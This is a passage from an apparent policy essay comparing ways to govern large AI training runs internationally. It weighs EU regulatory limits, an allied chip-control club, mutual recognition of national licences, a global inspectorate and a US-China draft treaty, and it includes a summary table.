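- A model that a company trains in Texas or Shenzhen and uses only internally would probably escape.
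- No international agency verifies the Commission's findings, so China and the United States have no particular reason to accept them.

Europe's small share of the world's compute is another handicap. Euratom covers a large nuclear industry inside its territory, whereas most of the important AI training happens outside the EU. The Commission could order an American model off the European market, but it could not send inspectors to an American data centre without American consent.

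The Commission could close some of these gaps with new legislation. A register of large data centres would be a good start, and the Commission's nuclear inspectors know how to keep such records. Requiring a licence to train AI models would be much more contentious, because many European governments worry that their companies are already too far behind. Europe's regulator now has strong powers over sales but weak powers over production, and these powers are too new to judge by their results.

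### Other places to start

Belfield would begin with allies and leave agreements with adversaries until last. Governments would first require risk assessments for large training runs, and might later require approval in advance. An international agency, probably without China, would harmonise these rules and monitor compliance. Members would sell advanced chips only to countries that complied, and might eventually build the largest models together.

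This route has the advantage that allies make nearly all of the most advanced chips. Belfield thinks a chip register could begin with reports from only six companies. Denying a country new chips would also become more effective with time, because old ones fall behind quickly. But China would be outside the system and would have even more reason to build its own supply chain. The allies might license their own developers very well and still be unable to inspect the laboratory that worried them most. Their 2026 declaration on supply chains shows that a club is forming, but its purpose is to protect technology rather than to check whether models are safe.

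National licensing with mutual recognition would need less central authority. Each country would license its own developers, and other countries would accept the licence if they trusted the regulator. Belfield describes a related proposal in which an international body certifies whole jurisdictions, as similar organisations do in aviation and shipping, instead of inspecting individual companies. The Toronto company would then apply to Canada's regulator, and no American or Chinese inspector could veto its run.

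Mutual recognition is vulnerable to a country that grants licences too easily to attract developers, which Belfield calls a "compute haven". Other countries would have to stop recognising its licences, and perhaps stop supplying it with chips. Mutual recognition also depends on national licences, and the United States has no federal licence for training AI models. Scholefield and colleagues suggest a more centralised version, in which a network of national AI safety institutes would oversee audits and could pause development if the risk was unacceptable.

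Andersson Sundén and colleagues prefer a new global inspectorate, partly modelled on the organisation that enforces the chemical weapons ban. It would rely mainly on continuous monitoring of indicators such as electricity use and chip exports, and would send inspectors when something looked wrong. Unusual computing patterns would trigger an inspection automatically, because governments are often unwilling to accuse a country with a powerful ally.

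The 2025 draft treaty shows why that idea is attractive. It requires the council to agree unanimously before a challenge inspection, so China or the United States could block a visit to its own sites. The draft relies instead on each power to do its own verification, using its intelligence services and all the data the technical body collects. This would probably satisfy the two powers better than a neutral inspectorate would, but other countries would depend on one of them to share its findings.

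A global inspectorate would be slow to build and hard to staff. The IAEA did not have a model agreement for comprehensive safeguards until 14 years after it was founded. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the salaries of international inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, compared with $500,000 to $3 million for senior engineers at leading AI companies. They leave aside whether relations between the United States and China would allow such a treaty.

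| Starting point | Who would decide on the Toronto application | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| US-China inspection only | Nobody, since there is no licence | Leaves out other countries |
| Allied club (Belfield) | Canada, under common safeguards | Leaves out China |
| Mutual recognition | Canada | Lax regulators |
| Global inspectorate (Andersson Sundén and colleagues) | Not settled | Slow to build and hard to staff |
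| 2025 draft treaty (Scher and colleagues) | American and Chinese inspectors, who must both agree | No independent appeal |

Mutual recognition of licences probably combines best with two-country inspection. China would have little reason to accept an American licence on trust, but it might accept one whose factual conditions its own inspectors could check. The United States could treat Chinese licences likewise, and neither country would need a common licensing authority. Canada could join by opening its sites on the same terms, ideally to a shared inspectorate, since separate arrangements between every pair of countries would soon become unmanageable. China and the United States could try this on a small scale by accepting each other's certificates that a declared run had stayed below an agreed limit.
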